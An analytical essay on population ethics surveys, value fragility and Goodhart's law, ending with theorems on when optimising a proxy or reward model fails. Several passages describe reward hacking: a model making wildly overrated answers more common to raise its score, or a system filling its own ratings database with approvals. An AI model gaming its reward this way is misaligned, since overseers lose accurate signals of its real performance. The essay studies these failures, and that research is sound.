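Philosophers usually test these views against their own intuitions. Caviola and colleagues instead asked American adults about population ethics in nine online experiments. They report 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the checks for attention and understanding.

In three of the experiments, people imagined a world with both happy and unhappy inhabitants and said what share would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Torture may be more intense than love, so the researchers repeated the question with mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were exactly equal in intensity.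 The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. Many people therefore weigh happiness and suffering almost equally, while others give suffering much more weight.

Taken as weights on suffering, these averages range from about 1.5 to 3, even though both figures come from asking similar people similar questions. World A ties with the version of world B that has 10 billion people in misery at a weight of 2.1, so a system that used 1.5 would choose B and one that used 3 would choose A.

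In two other experiments, participants weren't neutral about creating happy people. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), they rated adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral people at 5.06, and adding one extremely unhappy person at 3.08. Both ratings are about one point from the midpoint, so the participants didn't share the view, which many philosophers find natural, that creating an unhappy person is bad but creating a happy person is neutral. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, also found little support for this view. Only 15% of respondents thought that a possible child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have it.

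The remaining experiments tested how much total and average happiness mattered to participants. When everybody was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, in line with the total view. But they slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion, perhaps because they worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. When two populations had the same total happiness, participants clearly preferred the smaller one, which had the higher average. This may be partly because averages are easier to see, since only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were the same.

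Caviola and colleagues also tested cases where the two measures conflict. Participants preferred 100,000 people at 90 over 1,000 people at 100, were roughly indifferent when the larger group was at 70, and preferred the smaller group when the larger one was at 50. They did not prefer the larger group even when it had a billion happy people at 50. Caviola and colleagues didn't ask about lives as poor as those in world B, but on this evidence most participants would probably choose A.

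The strangest result was that participants tended to favour adding unhappy people to an even unhappier population because this raised the average. They compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90 (near-total misery), and tended to prefer the larger population in all three cases. But when asked in general terms, they said it was bad to create new unhappy people, even if they would be less unhappy than everyone else.

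In two experiments, the researchers told some participants to answer from the gut and others to think carefully. Those who reflected gave more weight to totals. When comparing 100,000 people at happiness level 70 with 1,000 at level 100, participants who answered from the gut slightly preferred the smaller group on average (3.51 on a seven-point scale), while those who reflected slightly preferred the larger one (4.21). The effect was modest. People who reflected still preferred the smaller group when the larger one was at level 50, and most of those who considered the extra miserable people still favoured adding them.

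Telling people to think harder may mostly encourage them to do the multiplication, so their reflective answers aren't necessarily their real views. The researchers don't claim that the total view is more rational. They also think that gut answers might favour totals when totals are easier to work out than averages.

In one experiment, about a quarter of the participants misunderstood what 0 on the welfare scale meant, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Answers also depended on the wording in preliminary studies, where people demanded a higher share of happy inhabitants when asked if they would press a button to create a population than when asked if the population was good. All the participants were American, so the results don't show whether people in other countries have the same intuitions.

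### Why everyday choices reveal so little

People who disagree about A and B can live together without ever discovering it, because most choices don't affect how many people exist. If n is fixed, the total (n × Q), average (Q), critical-level (n × (Q − c)) and variable-value (f(n) × Q) views all rank outcomes by Q. They therefore agree on whether a nurse should relieve a patient's pain, or which of two parks a town should choose. The person-affecting view usually agrees too, since the same people exist either way. Views that give extra weight to suffering can differ when giving one person pleasure means causing another pain, but they also favour helping people when nobody loses.

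Views in population ethics often agree even about policies that can change the size of the population. Budolfson and Spears use climate policy as their example. They cite projections that the world will most likely have about 10 billion people in 2050. If birth and death rates had moved immediately to the levels that keep a population steady, which no government could bring about, there would be about 9 billion, and emissions would be only a tenth lower. Policymakers therefore can't solve climate change by shrinking the population, whether or not a smaller population would be better.

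Limits on what is feasible also hide disagreements. Suppose one view favours cutting emissions by 12% a year and another by 8%, but governments can manage only 5%. Both views then recommend 5%. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* similarly argues that all the views may support the same climate policy, which would make the puzzles irrelevant in practice. These arguments depend on the limits, so they are much less reassuring about a decision-maker that could determine how many trillions of people will ever live. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that moral systems which agree on ordinary cases tend to diverge on extreme ones.

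Inferring a person's view from her everyday choices raises the same difficulty. A million choices between outcomes with the same number of people fit a critical level of 1, 3 or 30 equally well, so more data of this kind don't help. An observer can learn a little more from a choice that affects how many people are born. If a couple think that having a child with an expected lifetime welfare of 60 would make the world better, their critical level must be below 60. But this doesn't distinguish 1 from 3, and most couples have a child for their own reasons, regardless of whether they think it would make the world better.

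To find out more, someone would have to ask people directly about populations like A and B. Caviola and colleagues found that people's answers to these questions changed with how the questions were asked and how long people thought about them.

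## How much would be lost if the future followed slightly wrong values?

A description of human values could be slightly wrong about more than population ethics. It could also misstate what makes a life go well, or omit something that people care about but never think to mention. Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay Value is Fragile argued that errors like these would be ruinous if a powerful optimiser shaped the whole future by the faulty description. He wrote that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the optimiser's goals inherited human morals in reliable detail.

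### A future without boredom

Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves one thing out of the description of human values. If the description leaves out boredom, a civilisation might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If it leaves out contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If it leaves out consciousness, the future might contain beings that behave as if they are flourishing but feel nothing.

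In *In Praise of Boredom*, a companion piece from the same month, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thought the future would lose most of its expected value if it lacked any one of them. But he also wrote that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these three, which suggests he didn't expect every difference in values to be ruinous.

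The examples rest on an argument that good futures are rare. A comment in the essay's discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, compares people who expect a good future without careful aim to people who keep finding reasons why their lottery ticket will win. Only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to arrange the world are good, so a process that has lost the information about which ones are good is very unlikely to produce one.

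Yudkowsky also imagined an exact description of worthwhile happiness 1,000 bytes long, about the length of a paragraph. He expected the value of the resulting future to fall rapidly as the description mutated. How fast it would fall depends on whether the description works like a computer program, which one wrong character can stop from running, or like a paragraph of English, which readers can usually understand despite a typo.

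### Are these errors typical?

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied that the examples are unusual because each leaves out a whole item. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nose. A person writing a description by hand might do that, but a neural network trained on photographs almost never draws a face without a nose. She therefore guessed that learned values would be much closer to the real ones than values written down by hand. She also thought that a hundred people working for a hundred years on a written description might get quite close.

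Grace's comparison is more reassuring about systems that imitate good behaviour than about maximisers, which search for whatever scores highest. A network that draws faces produces typical ones, but the image that a face detector scores highest may not look like a face to anyone. One commenter on her post expected a maximiser to find and exploit errors of this kind in its model of human morality.

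Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually while people can still change them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than that influence grows. She pointed out that companies and political processes already push the world in directions that people don't want, and that laws and social pressure push back. Even if slightly wrong values became permanent, she thought people might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one they could have designed after thousands of years of thought. She offered these as open empirical questions and didn't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

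### Would other people's values be just as dangerous?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked what the fragility argument implies about human beings. He reconstructs it as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, in which a slightly wrong description of values stops matching the correct one once a powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar options. A top score on the wrong description is then no evidence that an outcome is good, and people should expect the outcome to be almost worthless, about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter.

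Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because its defenders still have to explain when and why the two descriptions stop matching. But he noticed that it isn't specific to AI and sets no minimum size for the error. If it works, it applies to any optimiser whose values differ from yours, including other people.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or a life in an experience machine. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they had the power. Classical and negative utilitarians often have similar backgrounds and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians, who hold the total view, would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure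 might each see the other's universe as a waste.

Scott Alexander explains this kind of disagreement with a map of the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, because they all follow the same route. After that, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. People develop their moral systems to fit the same familiar cases, so the systems agree about those cases. This agreement is little evidence of where each system would lead if someone followed it to its logical conclusion.

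A person's values also change during her life. As Carlsmith puts it, she might read a book, fall in love or have indigestion and never be quite the same again. If any difference in values ruins an optimised future, she should fear her own future self and could safely trust only her present self to rule the universe.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. To avoid it, someone could argue that people's values would become very similar if they reflected for long enough, that ordinary differences between people's values aren't the kind that would be ruinous, or that no one will ever have that much power. Each of these is a substantial claim that needs evidence.

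Carlsmith himself thinks that many people, given complete power, would create a future far better than one in which an AI has turned everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future. He dislikes experience machines, but he would give up a lot to get a universe of them instead of one of paperclips. If he is right, at least some differences in values leave much of the future's worth intact. An AI's errors could still do more harm than these differences between people, who have similar bodies, brains and upbringings that an AI lacks.

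One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people's values might be compatible because each person partly wants others to get what they want. If Ann ruled the universe and cared about Ben in this way, even an extreme pursuit of her values would include giving Ben whatever he wanted, however strange she found it. Yudkowsky and Soares described a similar idea, a machine whose goal refers to people and to whatever those people are trying to do.

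Another commenter argued that even selfish people can share a goal. Suppose everyone wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care if others starve. Each would do badly if a selfish rival ruled, but they would all be happy with a system that fed everyone. This works as long as there is enough for everyone, which there wouldn't be if two people each wanted every galaxy.

### Is population growth dangerous too?

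Another commenter used population growth to test the claim that powerful beings with different values make the world worse for everyone else. If the claim were true, population growth would be bad for us, because newcomers have their own values and reduce everyone else's share of power. He doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though his share of power would be ten times larger there. More people bring more inventions and trade, which can give each person more control over their own life even as their share of power falls.

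He thought the same might be true of a world with 80 billion agents of roughly human ability, 90% of them AIs. But he warned that it could turn out very badly if the AIs were warlike or united against people.

Someone replied that Carlsmith was asking a different question, about what happens when one agent gains control of everything. In ordinary life people's concerns overlap a lot, and almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. New people also arrive with little power, so the population example doesn't show that it would be safe to give any of them complete control.

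The participants also disagreed about what counts as a loss. Another participant argued that a slower-growing society might eventually become just as rich, and would leave each original member with a larger share. The first commenter answered that without rapid progress he would be dead by then. Someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life has reason to welcome rapid growth, but someone who wants distant galaxies used in a particular way may care more about her share.

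### Measuring a future by a gamble

We need a scale for the value of futures to say how much value would be lost by following a wrong description of human values. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose a scale from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the "best feasible future", which is one at least as good as 99.99% of the ways things could go for humanity. The essay is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which is about improving the futures in which humanity survives.

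Every other future gets its value from a gamble:

value of F = p, if F for certain is exactly as good as a probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise

For example, if someone thinks a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best one and a 70% chance of extinction, its value on her view is 0.3. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9.

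One test case for the scale, on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, is a future called common-sense utopia. It has a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. If this future is worth less than 0.5, people ought to choose a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction over this future for certain.

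Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this doesn't seem intuitively right, and that futures with low scores could still "be truly wonderful, in absolute terms". A low score only means that something much better was possible.

A moral view is easygoing if many of the futures humanity might reach come close to the best one, and fussy if very few do. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a view as fussy if, on that view, the chance of a mostly great future is less than 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it may be.

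A common-sense utopia could fall short in ways its inhabitants wouldn't notice. It might be far too small, or have the wrong balance between the number of people and how well they live. Its citizens might own conscious digital minds as if they were ordinary software. If they gave these minds the vote instead, the minds might soon outnumber them and take control, which would be a great loss if human values matter in a special way.

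The people of this future might also be wrong about what makes a life good. If only conscious experience matters, lives full of friendship and achievement might use resources that could have produced far more bliss. If friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe full of blissful minds with neither would lack almost everything of value. Even whether to settle other stars has no safe answer, because some people would see settling them as a catastrophe and others would see leaving them empty as one.

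### When one flaw spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one mistake could cost so much. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is

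0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A quarter of futures are worth more than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Because the factors are multiplied, one bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise good future. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

They compare this to a person with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression. She is one problem away from having one of the best lives possible, but her wellbeing may be closer to that of an average person.

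The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one of these questions right might be more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the average value of the future rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and the share of futures worth more than 0.5 rises from less than one in a thousand to 13%.

The size of the errors also matters. If every factor is 0.95, five of them multiply to 0.77, so a description that is slightly wrong about everything loses less than a quarter of the value. With fifty such factors, it loses about 92%. The model therefore supports value fragility if values have many separate parts, or if the description gets one part badly wrong, as in Yudkowsky's examples. It gives little support if there are few parts and every error is small.

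Multiplying the factors is a strong assumption. If diversity is one of them and scores 0, the whole future scores 0. A galaxy of happy, free and identical people would then be no better than extinction, which is hard to believe even for someone who values diversity. If the factors were averaged instead, a complete failure on one of five would lose at most a fifth of the possible value.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

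Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to identify fussy moral views without relying on this model. They begin with linear views, on which the best achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. The total view in population ethics is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

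On a linear view, a civilisation that filled every galaxy might still fall far short of the best possible future, because some uses of resources may be much better than others. If the best use produces 100 units of value per star and a good but ordinary use produces one, a universe of good, ordinary lives has 1% of the value of the best possible one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell as evidence that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's memories of intense experiences are a weak guide to minds very different from ours.

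Linear views can require extreme gambles. On such a view, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people who reject this conclude that value is bounded, meaning it can never exceed some limit.

A bound on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing. If the bound applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so the view works like a linear one in practice.

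The limit might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. If this limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia could already come close to it. But the result then depends on whether we combine good and bad things before or after applying the limit.

To see why, suppose that x is an amount of good measured in common-sense utopias, each of which takes up about one star system, and that its value is

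v(x) = x/(1 + x)

One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and no number of them is worth more than 1. Bad things follow the same formula with a minus sign. There are about 10²² stars within reach. Suppose people fill all but one of them with good lives, and the remaining one is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good.

If we apply the formula to good and bad things separately, the good lives are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad star system −0.5, for a total of 0.5. With any more suffering, the future would no longer count as mostly great. The bad star system is only one part in 10²² of the whole. If the world's wealth today were $400 trillion, the same fraction would be four millionths of a cent. This view is fussy because a future must have practically nothing bad in it to count as mostly great.

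If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the value is almost exactly 1, even if 30% of the stars are bad, because the surplus of good is still enormous. This is the narrow kind of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider easygoing. It puts a low limit on the difference humanity makes, and it subtracts bad from good before applying that limit.

They find this view hard to believe. It implies that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, the value is 0, as bad as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star then raises the value to 0.5, though almost nothing has changed. Views that limit only the value of humanity's contribution can also favour one option even when another gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of value.

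If the easygoing view sets no lower limit on how bad a future can be, it might even imply that extinction is preferable. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a one in 10,000 chance of the worst is enough to cancel out an otherwise certain best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their case is strongest against anyone who thinks a bound on value is enough to solve the problem. But the linear view's implications about gambles are also hard to accept, and someone who finds them less plausible than the sudden jump from 0 to 0.5 has a reason to keep an easygoing view.

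They also assume that a moral view can rank every pair of uncertain futures consistently, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. Arrhenius's theorem shows that many people's intuitions about populations can't all fit into one consistent ranking, so a person's actual values may not determine a single number for each future.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone divides her confidence equally between a linear view and two bounded ones. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view, for an average of about 0.53.

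But averaging like this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. A supporter of the linear view could object that much more is at stake on her view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this assumption matters by comparing two plans. The cautious plan gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky plan gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Under the simple average, the cautious plan is much better, and the risky plan is far worse than extinction. When they set the stakes by comparing the views in pairs, the risky plan is much better. A third method puts the cautious plan slightly ahead. A developer who avoids choosing one moral view therefore still has to choose a method for combining several, and a small change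 in that method can reverse the decision.

### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

A good future can be a small target and still be likely, if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers build aircraft all the time. People might likewise reach a near-best future if, after enough reflection, most of them discovered what was good and wanted to bring it about. Differences between people's values would then be temporary, and even a dictator might eventually make good choices.

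People today agree on many things, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. A person who wants to feel as much pleasure as possible and a person who wants to achieve her goals both benefit from a cure for malaria. Once technology lets them redesign their minds, they may want very different lives.

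People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their values could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they choose, but over a hundred miles a small difference in direction can leave them far apart.

The moral progress of recent centuries is another reason for hope, but an uncertain one. People judge the past by modern values, so it isn't surprising that history seems to have moved in the right direction. Some of that progress happened because oppressed groups organised and protested. Chickens, people who don't exist yet, and digital minds designed never to complain can't do that.

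Advanced AI could help by correcting the factual mistakes and errors in reasoning that cause many moral disagreements. It could also let people explore where millions of years of reflection would lead them, but they might not want to act on the conclusions. Someone buying her partner a birthday present would probably still buy it even if she suspected that, after endless reflection, she would see no reason to put her partner's interests above a stranger's.

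Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. The evidence for this is weak so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

Much also depends on whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, careful thinkers might discover them and come to agree. But the truth might seem so strange that people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, each person starts from her own attitudes and reflects by her own rules. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason they would settle on the same answer out of so many.

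This argument is persuasive about exact agreement. It matters less if people's values are easygoing, because rough agreement would then be enough.

Agreement might not be a sign of truth, either. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that evolution gave people their values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were correct. They compare this to learning that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If evolution has misled everyone in the same way, people could all agree after long reflection and still be wrong, just as raters can agree because they share a bias.

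The loss depends on how serious the error is. Dale and Saad distinguish values that are badly wrong about important matters from values that are roughly right but draw slightly crude moral distinctions. An AI that copied roughly right values might miss the ideal but stay within what they call "tolerable bounds". If human values are badly wrong, even a perfect copy could lead to moral catastrophe, though they add that this might be no worse than what people would do by acting on those values themselves. They regard these arguments as extremely controversial, and the more sweeping ones as the least plausible.

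People might not need to agree if they can bargain. Suppose one group would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and another holds the total view. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second the other 20 billion or so galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This works because the first group needs so little space. If both groups held linear views with different ideals, an equal split would give each only about half of what it wanted.

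If most views are fussy, Forethought thinks such a compromise is the most likely route to a mostly great future, but only under the right conditions. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. These arguments raised his estimate to 5–10%.

### Falling short without dying out

An average of 5% to 10% is compatible with futures in which nobody dies early or suffers, so it is not a prediction of disaster. On a linear view, common-sense utopia and extinction both score close to 0 because both are measured against billions of galaxies put to the best possible use. The small difference between their scores represents the entire lives of the hundred billion people who would live in that utopia.

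Arguments about fussy values therefore don't show that an AI with slightly wrong values would kill anyone. Yudkowsky bases his prediction of extinction on separate arguments about why a system would want to kill people and how it could, rather than on his examples about boredom and experience machines.

A shortfall in value can still be permanent. The first settlers to reach other stars might keep control of them forever, so later generations might be unable to undo a bad choice. The loss could also happen without AI taking control, because people could choose a mediocre future themselves and be perfectly happy with it.

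One critic of the Forethought series thinks it sets the wrong goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The critic would rather keep improving the ship and steer it towards better parts of the sea, even if it never finds the island. He accepts that this probably means settling for less than the best, but thinks the result could be very good in absolute terms. He also doubts that aiming for a near-best future would achieve one.

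The choice of scale affects what people should work on. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival, and the future is worth 0.1 on average if it survives. The expected value is 0.05. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.5. Someone with easygoing values might put the average surviving future at 0.8, for an expected value of 0.4. Making survival certain would then raise the expected value to 0.8, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it only to 0.5.

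## When does maximising a slightly wrong measure go badly wrong?

A system that maximises a slightly wrong measure of human values may lose almost nothing or everything. Researchers have proved theorems with both conclusions, which are compatible because the theorems make different assumptions about the errors and about how hard the system searches.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Let U(x) be the score that a proxy gives option x, and V(x) its true value. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε (epsilon). If a is the option with the highest score and b is the truly best option, then

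V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest proxy score. A system that maximises the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. If ε is one point, two options truly worth 88 and 90 could both score 89, and the system might pick the one worth 88.

The bound holds no matter how many options there are or how capable the system is. It is a precise version of Wentworth's remark in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that an approximation is harmless if it is accurate everywhere.

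The loss can be even smaller when value changes smoothly. Suppose the comfort of a room falls with the square of its distance from 21°C. Setting the thermostat one degree too high loses one unit of comfort, and setting it a tenth of a degree too high loses only a hundredth of a unit. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes the same point about smooth measures in general, but adds that putting a minus sign in front of a measure is also a tiny change, and it makes a maximiser produce the worst possible outcome. This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound, which requires the errors in the scores to be small. A small change to a measure's definition can cause large errors in its scores, as when the minus sign makes an option worth 100 score −100.

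Developers cannot easily know that a proxy is accurate everywhere, because they can check it only on options that they can produce and judge for themselves. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

### Errors that are small on average

Suppose one option in every million is a disaster worth 0, but the proxy scores it 101. The other options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the proxy scores them correctly. The average error is about 0.0001 points, and a developer who checks 1,000 random options will find no error 99.9% of the time.

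If a system picks the highest-scoring of n random options, the chance that it picks a disaster is

1 − 0.999999ⁿ

This is about 0.1% for 1,000 options and 63% for a million. But searching harder also helps, because the best of many ordinary options is better than the best of a few. The average outcome is worth about 91 when the system considers ten options, 99.8 when it considers 1,000, and 37 when it considers a million. The ideal number in this example is about 1,000.

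A system's regret is how much worse the outcome it brings about is than the best one available. Low error in training doesn't guarantee low regret, because training error is an average over data that may hardly include the options a maximiser picks. The example may even understate the problem, because a system that improves its plans step by step towards higher scores could reach the disaster after considering far fewer than a million options.

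Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to keep total commuting time short, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible. Once the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the original driving policy.

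### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different problems, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

In regressional Goodhart, someone who selects for a high score also selects for error in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so the team will probably be better than a random one, but the tallest people aren't the best players. This happens to some degree with any inexact measure.

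In the extremal kind, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line that matches a curve only over a short stretch. Or the world may work differently there, as when wind speed stops depending on height in the usual way above a certain altitude.

The causal kind occurs when acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. Building many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind. A teacher who changes a pupil's grade improves the measure without teaching the pupil anything.

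In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras for the reward.

A reward model that overrates answers unlike any in its training data is an example of the extremal kind. A system that fills its own ratings database with approvals is an example of the causal kind, like the teacher. Most of the theorems concern the first two kinds. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

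### When errors follow a bell curve

Suppose a score is the sum of the true value and an error:

U = V + X

The simplest case is one in which V and X are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post by Thomas and Kwa, gives the expected true value of an option that scores t:

expected V = t × Cov(U, V) / Var(U)

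Var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. If V and X both have a variance of 1, the covariance of U and V is 1 and the variance of U is 2, so the expected true value is half the score. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. High scores therefore overstate the true value on average, but selecting for higher scores still increases it.

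Halving every score corrects the disappointment without changing which option comes first. But the correction can change the order if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose option A scores 6 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 8 with an error variance of 3. A is worth 3 on average and B only 2, so A is the better choice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend this result to bell curves in which value and error are related, as long as value varies more than error. They also prove that, among options scoring above a cut-off, the correlation between score and true value approaches zero as the cut-off rises, because the remaining options all have nearly the same score. They call this "benign" because the average true value keeps rising with the cut-off.

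The bell-curve case is reassuring partly because it assumes that score and value have the same relationship at every level. A proxy that works on ordinary options then also works on extreme ones, so the extremal problem can't arise.

### When huge errors are too common

When errors follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of those above four standard deviations are also above five. Because extreme errors are so rare, an option with a very high score usually has both a fairly large error and a fairly high true value.

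Other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Then about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and about 97% of the errors above 100 are also above 101.

If true value still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about one option in 10²³ has a true value above 10, while one in 1,000 has an error above 10. Practically every option that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error. The average true value of these options is about 0.3, and for options that score above 100 it is about 0.03. Selecting for higher scores helps at first, but selecting only for extremely high scores is barely better than choosing at random.

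Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in general, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, that if value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the gain in true value disappears as the cut-off rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit.

A commenter on the earlier post disliked the word "catastrophic" for a result that leaves people no worse off than if they hadn't selected at all. A co-author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. He agreed that when the error is independent of the true value, the average true value can't fall below its starting level. A better option needs a smaller error to pass the cut-off, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse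 one. But he added that the starting level might itself be terrible if it means a superintelligence that does something random to the world.

### Does a penalty for change help?

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual penalty on a model's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting behaviour needn't help if errors give the scores heavy tails. A model can then raise its average score by any amount while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

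A model can raise its score without improving its answers by making a few wildly overrated answers slightly more common. With the heavy-tailed errors from the example above, suppose a model raises the probability of an answer with an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Its average score rises by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead raises the probability of an error above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, it gains the same 15 points at a divergence of only 0.0003. In both cases, nearly all its answers stay the same, so their true value hardly changes. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, these divergences could raise the average error by at most 0.55 and 0.02 points respectively.

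This theorem doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such behaviour exists, and training may not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence both keep growing, in which case true value could still improve. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the score, but a trading system with capped rewards and penalties would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

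Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They used a search algorithm to find inputs with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of over 13. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so they couldn't rule out heavy tails.

### A penalty that provably limits the damage

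Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each outcome's probability, divides it by the starting probability, and adds up the results. The two tricks with overrated answers have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. Penalising the chi-squared divergence therefore gives both tricks a very large penalty.

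The reason it works is a simple inequality:

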